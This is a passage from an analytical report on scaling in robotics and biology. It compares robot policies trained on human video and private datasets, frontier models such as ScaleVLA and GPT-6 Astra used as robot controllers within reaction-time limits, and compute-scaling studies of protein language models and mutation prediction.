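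Lower error correlated with better performance on a real robot with 22-jointed hands. The robot had to separate playing cards, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. Training on human video worked best when Zheng and colleagues followed it with training on a small dataset of people and robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes, which contained about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings.

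*Motus2* (2026) found a similar pattern on five real-robot tasks, including screwing in a light bulb. A policy built on a general video model, with no pretraining on human hands, failed every attempt. Pretraining on video of people raised average success to 51%, and further training on robot data raised it to 84%.

The largest dataset of this kind belongs to the American start-up Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced in August that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of human video. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company trained four versions of the model on increasing amounts of video, from 1,000 hours to a million. After some additional robot training, the four versions scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks. The versions trained on 100,000 hours or less scored 0% at turning a key in a lockbox, while the version trained on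 a million hours scored 90%.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) shows where such gains appear by pretraining policies on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video and testing them in simulation. The table lists its results alongside Xiaomi's and Dyna's.

| Source and test | Hours of data | Success rate | Gain per tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, real robots in new rooms | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 points |
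| Dyna Robotics, 14 tasks | 1,000 to 1 million | 20% to 53% | 11 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, familiar scenes | 100 to 50,000 | 87% to 89% throughout | almost none |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, unfamiliar scenes | 100 to 50,000 | 49% to 73% | 9 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, randomised scenes | 100 to 50,000 | 21% to 43% | 8 points |

Success in unfamiliar scenes was still rising at 50,000 hours of video, but a developer that tested only in familiar scenes would have concluded that 100 hours was enough.

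Even without a plateau, each further point takes more data than the last when every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. At 11 points per tenfold increase, Dyna would need more than two billion hours of video to reach 90% on its 14 tasks. Other improvements, such as more robot data for each task, would presumably come first.

Dyna's results also show that task success can improve much more than prediction error. The error reportedly falls as the hours of video to the power −0.018, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by only 12%. Over the same range, the score on the 14 tasks more than doubled.

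### Synthetic data

The large data experiments of 2026 relied mostly on recordings of people and real robots, although simulators and video models could supply far more hours than people can record. Simulation contributed 482 of the 6,692 hours of action data in RoboJEPA's training mixture, and GEN-1.5's pretraining used no simulation data. These experiments provide no comparable scaling curve for synthetic data.

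After learning from half a million hours of real-world data, GEN-1.5 could also use simulated demonstrations. Generalist showed it a task performed in a simulator, and a real robot then carried out the task with different objects and starting positions. So for some simple tasks, a simulator can replace the human demonstrator once a model has learned enough from the real world. This does not show that simulation could replace the earlier real-world training.

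Video models have so far been more useful to robotics as a starting point or a training method than as a source of unlimited data, which remains unproven. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a policy that predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. It can learn how scenes change from any video, including recordings that contain no robot commands. It adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. The general video model in *Motus2*, however, achieved no measurable success until its developers added real video of human hands.

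### Why public data seems to run out first

RoboJEPA's results seem to contradict those of the other studies because the experiments varied different things. Zholus and colleagues added compute while keeping the data fixed, whereas Generalist, Xiaomi, Wu and colleagues, and Dyna added data. Performance leveled off when only compute was added and kept improving when data was added, as expected if data is the main constraint.

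The rule of 20 tokens per parameter roughly estimates how much compute can be used efficiently on a dataset. With the encoding used above for GEN-0, RoboJEPA's 15,022 hours of video make 6.9×10¹⁰ tokens, enough for about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP. RoboJEPA's largest run used 66 times as much. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are enough for 4.6×10²³ FLOP, about nine times what one pass with its largest model would take. The two runs may have used similar amounts of compute, but this was far more than the efficient amount for RoboJEPA's data and less than that for GEN-0's.

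The factor of 66 is very rough, but the ratios between the datasets are more certain. GEN-0's dataset had 18 times as many hours as RoboJEPA's video data and 40 times as many as RoboJEPA's action data.

Private datasets are probably more varied as well as larger, so volume may not be the whole explanation. Two collections, AgiBot World and Open X-Embodiment, supply 81% of RoboJEPA's hours of action data. By contrast, the human video in *EgoScale* covers 9,869 scenes and more than 43,000 objects. *DreamDojo* (2026) presents a world model pretrained on 44,000 hours of human video and reports that this video covers about 96 times as many skills as earlier datasets.

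The *Open-HumanWAM* results show that variety matters for unfamiliar scenes. But RoboJEPA's error flattened on unfamiliar scenes too, so an easy test cannot be the reason. Training RoboJEPA on 6,692 hours drawn at random from a private dataset such as Generalist's would be a cleaner experiment. If the error flattened at the same compute as before, the cause would be volume. If it flattened later or at a lower level, variety or quality would be partly responsible.

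The evidence on data quality is weaker. Generalist says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, and it published results for eight pretraining datasets that came from different suppliers and collection methods. Prediction error differed by only 4–5% between the best and worst datasets, and the dataset with the highest error scored best on some of the company's other measurements. The comparison did not vary volume, so it cannot show whether quality and diversity matter more than volume.

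A better match between the data and the robot can have a larger effect. In tests by Wu and colleagues, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14% of attempts on one robot and in 3–6% on the other three. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the large amount of data from that robot in the model's pretraining.

Zholus and colleagues found direct evidence that the training objective matters by changing it while keeping the same datasets. They first trained RoboJEPA to predict only two steps ahead from its own output. With this objective, more compute did not reliably improve performance on the obstacle task, and a 300-million-parameter model beat a one-billion-parameter model. For the last phase of training, they extended the predictions to ten steps and added sharper images. The new method used compute more efficiently beyond about 10²¹ FLOP and lowered the fitted irreducible error, and performance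 on the obstacle task began to rise predictably with compute. The original training method was therefore responsible for part of the apparent limit of the public data, although the sharper images may account for some of the gain.

The training objective can also change which data is useful. A policy that only imitates its recordings will copy any clumsy movements in them, so developers usually discard recordings of clumsy movements. *LDA-1B* (2026) trains a model to predict both movements and their consequences, and a failed grasp still shows what a movement leads to. Adding low-quality recordings, which made up 30% of the data, improved the model's results by 10%.

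Data volume is the best-supported explanation for why RoboJEPA flattened and the private models did not, followed by the training objective. Variety probably contributes, but these experiments do not separate it from volume. Companies with large private datasets therefore have some room to scale up training, and Xiaomi's shortage of compute suggests that not all of them have used it. Even so, using all of it would leave them well short of the frontier. With the same encoding and the same rule, training on even Dyna's million hours would use about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

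## Frontier models as robot controllers, and the limit set by reaction time

Present collections of robot data are too small for a frontier-sized training run, but robots can also benefit from the compute that other developers have already used to train models on text and images. In autumn 2026 researchers tried this in two ways, at the largest scale yet. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached a small movement module to a pretrained model with 552 billion parameters. In the other approach, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, operated the robot directly. Both worked better than small models on some tasks. But a robot has to respond to events as they happen, which limits how large and slow its model can be.

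### How a policy reuses a pretrained model

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a typical example. Its backbone, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, turns the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers that describe the scene. A second network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses these numbers to produce movements. It starts from random values and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a usable movement, a method called flow matching. During training, Ai and colleagues kept the action expert's corrections from reaching the backbone and trained the backbone on a more stable signal. The output is an action chunk, a short series of future commands. The robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the model computes a new one from fresh images.

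Most robot policies have small backbones. GR00T N1.7 uses one with 2 billion parameters. In an August 2026 essay on frontier models and robotics, Amelia Michael gives 3 billion for π0 and 7 billion for Figure's Helix. RT-2, with 55 billion, is an exception. Backbones are small partly because small models already parse commands well enough and partly because they run faster.

### The time available for each decision

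A robot's motors need commands at a steady rate. Policies in the simulated kitchens of the RoboCasa benchmark send 20 a second, and policies for two-handed tasks in another benchmark, DexJoCo, send 50. Humanoids also need a separate balance controller, which according to Michael adjusts the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second. A policy that computed 50 commands a second one at a time would have 20 milliseconds for each, including image processing.

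Few networks can run that fast on a robot's own hardware. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes a second. An ordinary network has to read every parameter at least once per decision, and each takes up two bytes in 16-bit arithmetic:

minimum time = 2 bytes × parameters / memory speed

| Backbone parameters | Minimum time on Jetson Thor |
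|---|---|
| 2 billion | 15 ms |
| 7 billion | 51 ms |
| 32 billion | 230 ms |
| 55 billion | 400 ms |

The real times are longer because the chip also has to do the arithmetic and run the action module. Storing the parameters in fewer bits shortens the times. At 16 bits, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would not fit in the memory.

Action chunks relax this limit. If a chunk contains n commands and the robot uses f commands a second, the chunk lasts n/f seconds. The robot can move without pausing if the policy finishes the next chunk within that time. For DexJoCo, Yu and colleagues used chunks of 30 commands, which last 0.6 seconds at 50 commands a second. On RoboCasa, they measured a delay of 115 milliseconds per chunk with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 216 milliseconds with the 552-billion-parameter one, both on data-centre chips. The table shows how many commands the robot needs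 in reserve to cover these delays.

| Commands a second | Time per command | Needed with 2B backbone | Needed with 552B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 ms | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 6 | 11 |
| 500 | 2 ms | 58 | 108 |

Even the small backbone is too slow to compute commands one at a time, so nearly every vision-language-action model must compute them in chunks. The larger backbone then only has to plan a little further ahead.

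The drawback is that the robot carries out each chunk without seeing what has changed. Suppose the policy starts computing a new chunk as soon as it finishes the last. If a glass slips just after the camera takes a picture, the slip first appears in the next picture, one delay later, and the response takes another delay to compute. With the 552-billion-parameter backbone, the two delays total about 430 milliseconds, in which the glass falls 90 centimetres. With the 2-billion-parameter backbone, it falls 26 centimetres. Neither policy would catch a glass falling from a low table, but both are fast enough to fold shirts or pack boxes.

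The limit on network size also keeps training compute low. The half-million hours of recordings in the earlier example came to 2.3 trillion tokens. One pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter network takes about 10²³ FLOP, roughly what NVIDIA used on robot data for GR00T-N1.5. To match Grok 4's training compute, a developer would need about 5,000 passes, or a network far too large for the robot's computer. The developer could still train a large network, then use it to train a small one or run it on a server.

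### ScaleVLA

Yu and colleagues at the Chinese robotics company Galbot compared six backbones with 2 to 552 billion parameters. The largest was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The other five came from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 families. Each backbone stayed frozen, so robot data changed only the action module, which started from the same random values every time. The robot data and training budget were also the same within each benchmark.

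The next table gives success rates in simulation. LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks, and Goal and Long are two of its parts. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings after training. The columns up to 32B show results for Cosmos-Reason2, except the 32B figures for RoboCasa and DexJoCo, which are for Qwen3-VL.

| Test | 2B | 8B | 32B | 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
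| LIBERO-PRO | 23.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 45.1% |
| RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | 42.8% | 45.6% | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| DexJoCo, objects varied | 37.1% | 38.1% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 10 demonstrations per task | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 50 demonstrations per task | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| LIBERO-Long, 10 demonstrations per task | 56.0% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
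| LIBERO-Long, 50 demonstrations per task | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the largest backbone scored 87.8% with 10 demonstrations per task, while the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, scored 85.6% with 50. A large pretrained model can therefore replace some robot data. The same fivefold reduction in data was not possible on the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long, where the largest backbone scored 75.0% with 10 demonstrations and the smallest scored 82.4% with 50. When trained on 50 demonstrations, the largest backbone beat the best smaller one by less than half a point, if at all, on both sets.

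Model size may not explain the whole gain. On RoboCasa, success stayed between 43% and 46% as backbones grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, then rose to 55% with the DeepSeek model. But that model also comes from a different family, with different training data and a different design. It passed 568 tokens per observation to the action module, compared with 212 for the others, so it may have conveyed more visual detail. On LIBERO-PRO, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 29.3% at 2 billion parameters to 22.8% at 32 billion. Testing DeepSeek models of several sizes with the same number of image tokens would better isolate the effect of size.

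Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. For this they added the backbone of π0.5, a small model that Physical Intelligence had trained on large amounts of robot data.

| Backbone | Familiar positions | Shifted positions | Median time to insert the plug | Median delay per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
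| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 s | 311 ms |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 s | 262 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552B) | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 s | 384 ms |

With only ten trials per policy, two equally good policies would differ by as much as 9 successes to 4 about 6% of the time by chance. The difference between 9 and 8 is no evidence that the largest backbone beats π0.5's, so robot data may have done about as much for a small backbone as pretraining on text and images did for a large one. The insertion times favour the largest backbone more clearly, but they cover only the successful trials. In those trials, the robot spent less time aligning the plug with the largest backbone, so it finished fastest even though that model was the slowest.

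A backbone with 276 times the parameters took only 1.9 times as long per chunk, partly because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a mixture of experts and uses only part of its network for each token. ScaleVLA also runs only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers and never generates text. The action module took about 70 milliseconds with every backbone, which was more than half the total for the smallest ones.

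That speed required four NVIDIA H200 chips, which together can draw 2,800 watts, compared with 130 for a Jetson Thor. If all layers are the same size, the 20 that ScaleVLA uses would take up about 138 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, slightly more than the Thor's memory. For now, a robot with this backbone needs a server and a reliable connection. This may be acceptable in a factory, but a robot outdoors or in a home with poor Wi-Fi would need a way to stop safely whenever the connection failed.

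### What a frontier backbone does to the compute gap

Epoch AI's rule on inherited compute counts a frozen backbone in full, so ScaleVLA's total includes all the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A rough guide to that amount is the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP. If the newer model took the same amount, Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as ScaleVLA, compared with 360 times as much as the largest robot model in Epoch's 2025 data. If the newer model took three times as much as DeepSeek-V3, the ratio falls to about 50. If it took the same amount but only the half of its layers that affect the robot are counted, the ratio rises to about 290.

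By this measure, choosing a different backbone more than halves the gap, but it hardly changes the compute spent on robot data. In the LIBERO runs with 5 to 50 demonstrations, Yu and colleagues updated the action module 5,000 times. If the module has a billion parameters and each update used 1,000 examples of 600 tokens, training took about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the inherited compute, although these were small benchmark runs. When Astra controls a robot directly, there is no gap if inherited compute is counted.

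### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a general-purpose model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. To control a robot, the model receives camera images, the robot's position and an instruction, and outputs a movement as numbers, such as how many centimetres to move the gripper. Ordinary control software carries out the movement, and the model receives new images. Researchers do not change the model's parameters.

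ScaleVLA's bibliography lists three 2026 studies of this kind of control, including NVIDIA's *Astranomy*. The most detailed is Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten tasks from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts and π0.5 in 36%. Neither model had trained on those tasks, most of which involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere. Astra's results were far more uneven across a wider range of tasks.

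*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials on eight real robots. Astra received written information about each robot, and sometimes advice on the task, but no demonstrations.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one robot arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding the way and searching, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

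The failures with plugs contrast with ScaleVLA's nine successes in ten, although the robots and plugs differed and ScaleVLA had trained on demonstrations of the task. One likely cause of the failures is poor judgement of distance. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's estimates of object depth in three simulated tasks were off by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. That is accurate enough to pick up a cup but not to align a plug. Supplying exact depth maps raised success on four difficult tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%.

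Touch helped even more, raising success on five tasks that depend on contact from 14% with camera images alone to 50% when Zhou and colleagues added the measured forces as text. Success rose to only 30% when they gave Astra the sensor's raw images instead. Some of the failures therefore come from how the robot's information reaches the model, which developers can fix without more training compute. Planning the motion itself remains difficult, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts on a new set of tasks that require precise combinations of moving and turning.

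Tasks that required continuous contact were harder still. In Galbot's tests, Astra had to keep a cylinder turning at a set speed between a robot hand's fingers. It kept the cylinder within tolerance for 0.5% of the time steps, compared with 77% for a small policy trained only for that task. Astra usually held on to the cylinder but did not release and reposition the fingers, which continuous turning requires.

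### Too slow for a moving world

Most of these benchmarks pause the simulated world while the model works. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an average computing time of 55 minutes. Astra would have to run roughly 40 to 400 times faster to keep up. The ratio is similar for walking. Galbot had Astra plan a humanoid's body movements for a 30-second run, which took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes. The robot did not reach its goal in any of five attempts. A specialised planner, which needs about 0.08 seconds per call, got it there in 13 seconds.

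Longer chunks cannot make up for such delays. At 50 commands a second, a 40-second call would require a chunk of 2,000 commands, and the robot would carry out the last of them using an image well over a minute old.

The paused clock also makes some simulated results look better than they would in practice. With demonstrations to study and ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, about three times its score within the normal limit. A real robot cannot always use the extra steps, because a dropped object may break and motors overheat. One trial ended when a robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated attempts to grasp an object. The same researchers built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but the decision took 8 seconds, and the egg was charred by the time the robot had turned off the burner.

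A faster policy can do most of the moving while Astra checks and corrects it. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Galbot compared Astra alone with Astra supervising a version of π0.5 trained for the benchmark:

| Controller | Success | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone (published results, reweighted) | 16% | none |
| Astra alone | 26% | 23 million |
| Astra supervising π0.5 | 48% | 12 million |

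π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements in the combined system. This division of labour does not always help. On the RoboLab tasks, where π0.5 had no specific training, the combination scored 92%, slightly below Astra alone. It is also expensive. At the rough price of $1 per million tokens in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a supervised attempt at one RoboDojo task costs about $12.

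### Could frontier models overtake robotics?

Michael considers robotics only loosely tied to frontier AI, because new model releases have rarely led directly to better robots, but adds that this could change abruptly. A frontier model might control robots directly, though at first it would more likely make the larger decisions and use a smaller policy for each movement. It might also build realistic simulations, extract movements from existing video or invent better training methods. Robotics scaling laws would then underestimate future progress, because they describe only the current method.

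The autumn studies weaken the first part of her argument. Astra, a general release, beat specialised policies on simple handling tasks without robot-specific training from the researchers, so at least one new frontier model did improve what robots can do. ScaleVLA's results are mixed. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference on RoboCasa, which fits Michael's view that the backbone is seldom the bottleneck. But the largest backbone helped most when there were few demonstrations and when the surroundings had changed, both of which are common for robots in use. It also sped up plug insertion, a task that depends little on understanding language.

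General ability still does not reliably predict ability with robots. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different vision-language models improved at 18 handling tasks by learning from their own attempts. Models with similar average scores on public benchmarks differed widely in how well they did at first, how fast they improved and what share of their allowed attempts they used.

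Of the routes Michael describes, a frontier model supervising a faster policy is the best supported so far. Epoch AI likewise expects off-the-shelf models to take on more of the slower decisions, such as where an object belongs or which step comes next. There is little evidence on the routes that would improve training. Galbot had Astra turn ordinary first-person videos into simulated scenes and movements for a humanoid. Three of the videos showed people moving an apple. In the simulation made from one of them, the humanoid completed the task by opening a pedal bin and dropping the apple in. In the other two, it lost the apple while lifting it. The work used 217 million tokens in total, which makes it an expensive source of training data.

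Michael also acknowledges that even a frontier model may not be able to make up for a lack of real-world robot data, and that ordinary scaling of robot policies may succeed first. The plug results are consistent with a need for such data, since Astra failed without demonstrations and the policies that had them mostly succeeded.

Frontier models have already absorbed one field, computer vision. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute before 2020. Language models then pulled ahead, and standalone vision models never caught up. Instead, vision became one of several abilities of the largest models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini. DeepMind tried to include robotics in May 2022 with Gato, a single network for text, games and robot control. It trained Gato with only 4×10²¹ FLOP, about a six-hundredth of what Google had used for PaLM a month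 earlier.

If general models absorb robotics as they absorbed vision, specialised robot models may never reach frontier compute, and the gap will mean much less as robots come to run on general models. But vision was easier to absorb. The web already held billions of images, many with captions, whereas recordings of movements and forces are scarce. A model can also take several seconds to describe a photograph without making the answer less useful.

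## What larger training runs have achieved in protein and genome modelling

Reaction time doesn't limit protein and genome models as it does robot policies, because a biologist can wait minutes or hours for a prediction. The biology models also have more training data, since public databases hold billions of sequences. Larger training runs have made protein models better at filling in missing amino acids and at generating varied proteins. There is much less evidence that larger runs help the models judge which mutations damage a protein, which is one of their most common uses.

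### What the loss measures

A protein language model that guessed at random among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, and better guesses lower it. To judge a mutation, biologists usually compare two of the model's probabilities for that position:

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

This works because evolution removes most harmful changes, so an amino acid that rarely appears at a given position is often bad for the protein. But how often it appears also depends on ancestry and on which species people have sequenced.

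Suppose that leucine and isoleucine work equally well at one position in a protein, but 95% of the protein's known versions have leucine because most come from closely related bacteria. A model that predicts these frequencies perfectly gives the change from leucine to isoleucine a score of −2.9, which wrongly suggests that the change is harmful. A cruder model that has learned only that the two are chemically similar might give them probabilities of 60% and 40%, for a score of −0.4. The cruder model has a higher loss but predicts the effect on function more accurately.

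*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) lists over-represented species and protein families among the main problems with biological data. Protein databases are also becoming more repetitive, as many new sequences are close relatives of old ones. UniRef100, a standard collection that merges only identical sequences, has grown faster than UniRef50, which keeps one representative of each group of sequences that are at least 50% identical.

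### Scaling studies of protein language models

For *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They compared masked models, which predict hidden amino acids from the sequence on both sides, with next-token models, which predict each amino acid from those before it. The team came mainly from BioMap and Tsinghua University, which developed xTrimoPGLM.

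Each model trained on 200 billion amino acids from a version of UniRef50 that holds about 15 billion, so it went through the data about 13 times. Going from 150 million to 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns for next-token models. The 3-billion-parameter masked model overfitted severely with all three ways of repeating the data that the team tried. The team did not use dropout, which has made repeated text more useful in some language model experiments.

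Cheng and colleagues then added metagenomic sequences, which researchers read directly from the DNA in samples of soil, seawater or gut contents. This gave them 194 billion amino acids from 939 million proteins. Loss on held-out proteins now fell steadily during training, and the models also did better on proteins with no detectable similarity to the training data.

With this larger dataset, the team set seven compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, trained networks of different sizes at each budget and looked for the size with the lowest loss. For masked models, the best loss followed

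L = 10.1 × C^(−0.034)

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 7.5%. Like Generalist's formula for robot data, this one leaves out irreducible error.

"Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models" tested its advice to use larger networks by training a masked model with 10.7 billion parameters on the compute budget of the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's ESM-2. It also trained a counterpart to ProGen2-xlarge, a next-token model, on that model's budget. Both new models did better than the originals on a range of tasks, which supports the advice, but they also had more varied training data, which may explain part of the gain.

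Serrano, Ciudad and Molina reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another 2024 study, *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* They trained masked models with 5 to 650 million parameters on up to 20.8 billion amino acids from UniRef50, using each only once. Every model levelled off at a loss of about 2.45, which is like choosing among 12 equally likely amino acids instead of 20.

The two groups also disagree about how to use more compute. The table shows what each fit implies for ten times as much, next to the results for text.

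| Study | Type of model | Network grows | Data grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | text | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | text | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | proteins, next-token | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | proteins, masked | 6.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Serrano and colleagues | proteins, masked | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |

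Serrano and colleagues call their loss fits uninformative. One of their extrapolations implies that the best network for 10¹⁷ FLOP has about 50 billion parameters. This is implausible, because a network that large could train on only 330,000 amino acids, or about a thousand proteins, within that budget.

They trained a 35-million-parameter model for an hour on one H100 and measured a perplexity of 11.43, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 11.43 equally likely options. The published figures are 10.98 for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 and 10.81 for xTrimoPGLM, which took roughly half a million times as much compute. If the figures are comparable, the extra compute reduced perplexity very little. But the larger models' figures come from another paper, which probably used different test proteins.

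Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence against a general plateau at a loss of 2.45. Their formula gives a masked model that loss at roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP and a loss of about 2.0 at 10²¹. The two studies also used different test proteins, but Cheng and colleagues' downward trend covers a thousandfold range of compute, while Serrano and colleagues' largest runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP. The plateau more likely reflects small runs on one dataset than a limit for protein models in general.

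### More sequences for ESMC

Biohub's ESMC is the clearest later test of whether more varied data restores the benefit of scale. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, led the development of the ESM models. In the Latent Space podcast interview *ESMFold2* (2026), he describes diminishing returns with ESM-2 that disappeared once the team added billions of noisy metagenomic sequences. The training set grew from about 50 million to 2.8 billion sequences. Neurohive reports that the quality of the model's internal representations then rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

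A copy of the model card *ESMC 6B* gives the training compute of the largest ESMC model as 2.37×10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of ESM3's. That is enough to train a model with 6 billion parameters on 6.6 trillion amino acids. If sequences average 200 amino acids, the model went through its data about 12 times, almost as often as the models that overfitted in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

The size of the network relative to the data probably explains the difference. In Lovelace and colleagues' law for repeated text, the overfitting penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times the parameters per distinct token. This product is about 2.4 for Cheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model on UniRef50, 20 times the 0.12 for ESMC. The law's constant comes from text, but this ratio does not depend on it.

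These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a hundred times ESMC's compute would achieve. Such a run would use 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, still only a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. According to Cheng and colleagues' fits, the best masked model for that budget would have about 2.9 trillion parameters and train on 1.4 trillion amino acids. Its loss would be about 14% below the lowest achievable with ESMC's budget.

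The sequences for such a run may already exist. Biohub's ESM Atlas covers 6.8 billion distinct sequences, or about 1.4 trillion amino acids at an average of 200 per sequence. But many of these are near-copies. When Biohub grouped proteins that were at least 70% identical, it got only about 1.1 billion groups, and one sequence from each would give perhaps 220 billion amino acids. Whether the run had enough data would depend on how much the near-copies add to training. The fits also come from runs at least 24,000 times smaller, and a network of 2.9 trillion parameters would be expensive for biologists to use.

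Biohub chose a much smaller network for ESMC than these fits imply. For the compute used to train ESMC, the fits give about 85 billion parameters and 480 billion amino acids. The model card describes only the two smaller versions of ESMC as overtrained, which suggests that Biohub's own measurements pointed to a smaller network and more training.

### The dispute over mutation prediction

ProteinGym, the standard benchmark for mutation prediction, collects more than 200 experiments in which laboratories made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. A model ranks the variants by the probability it assigns them, and its score is the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the laboratory's. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

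On ProteinGym's public leaderboard, ESM-2's score rises with model size up to 650 million parameters, where it reaches about 0.41. The 15-billion-parameter version scores about 0.40. The argument that protein language models have reached a ceiling rests mainly on these results.

Some smaller models do well by using information in addition to sequence. OpenProtein.AI's *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* presents PoET-2, a 182-million-parameter model that combines sequence with structure. The company says it outperforms models that are orders of magnitude larger. If so, developers can gain more from a better design or extra inputs than from more compute, though a larger PoET-2 might still perform better.

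*ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger models generally still had the highest scores on ProteinGym and on FLIP, another set of protein experiments. The ProtLingo model itself did best only on score per parameter. This result could be consistent with ESM-2's scores if performance stops improving with size somewhere around a billion parameters.

Spinner and colleagues tested the effect of training data rather than model size. They compared 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a protein language model with 120 million parameters, each trained on UniRef100 as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Scores on the ProteinGym benchmark rose unevenly, peaking at 0.38, and fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences.

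Predictions tended to improve for proteins with many known relatives, but improved less or got worse for those with few. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

Laboratory measurements improved predictions much more than additional sequences did. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to AMPLIFY's representations, the average correlation rose to 0.52 using 10% of the measurements in each dataset and to about 0.675 using 80%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the training and test data could include different mutations at the same position. In a rougher comparison using four β-lactamase experiments, training on one predicted the others about as well as a decade of growth in UniRef100 had. The overlap was even greater there, because the experiments measured nearly the same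 mutations.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, but their evidence is weak. They had only one training run for each year, so some of the variation between years may be chance, and an uneven curve is compatible with either a ceiling or continued progress.

Supporters of larger models mostly point to other tasks. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues largely from loss, reporting that protein models still appear undertrained long after the rules for text would stop training. Biohub evaluates ESMC on contact prediction, the task of identifying which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein. On proteins from CASP15, a 2022 structure prediction contest, ESMC matches or beats much larger models of the previous generation.

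Biased sampling may affect contact prediction less than it affects mutation ranking. When two positions in a protein touch, a change at one often survives only if the other changes too, and this correlation is detectable in the sequences even when one amino acid is far more common than the others at each position. Mutation ranking depends directly on how common each amino acid is.

Profluent trained its ProGen3 protein models at several sizes, up to a sparse network with 46 billion parameters that learned from 1.5 trillion amino acids. In the laboratory, it then had cells make proteins generated by models of different sizes. Larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. They also gained more from further training on laboratory measurements, which improved their mutation predictions and the proteins they generated.

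The two sides therefore measure largely different things:

| Evidence | Task | Result of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 on ProteinGym | ranking mutations without laboratory data | no gain beyond 650 million parameters |
| AMPLIFY (Spinner and colleagues) | ranking mutations, with more sequences | uneven gains |
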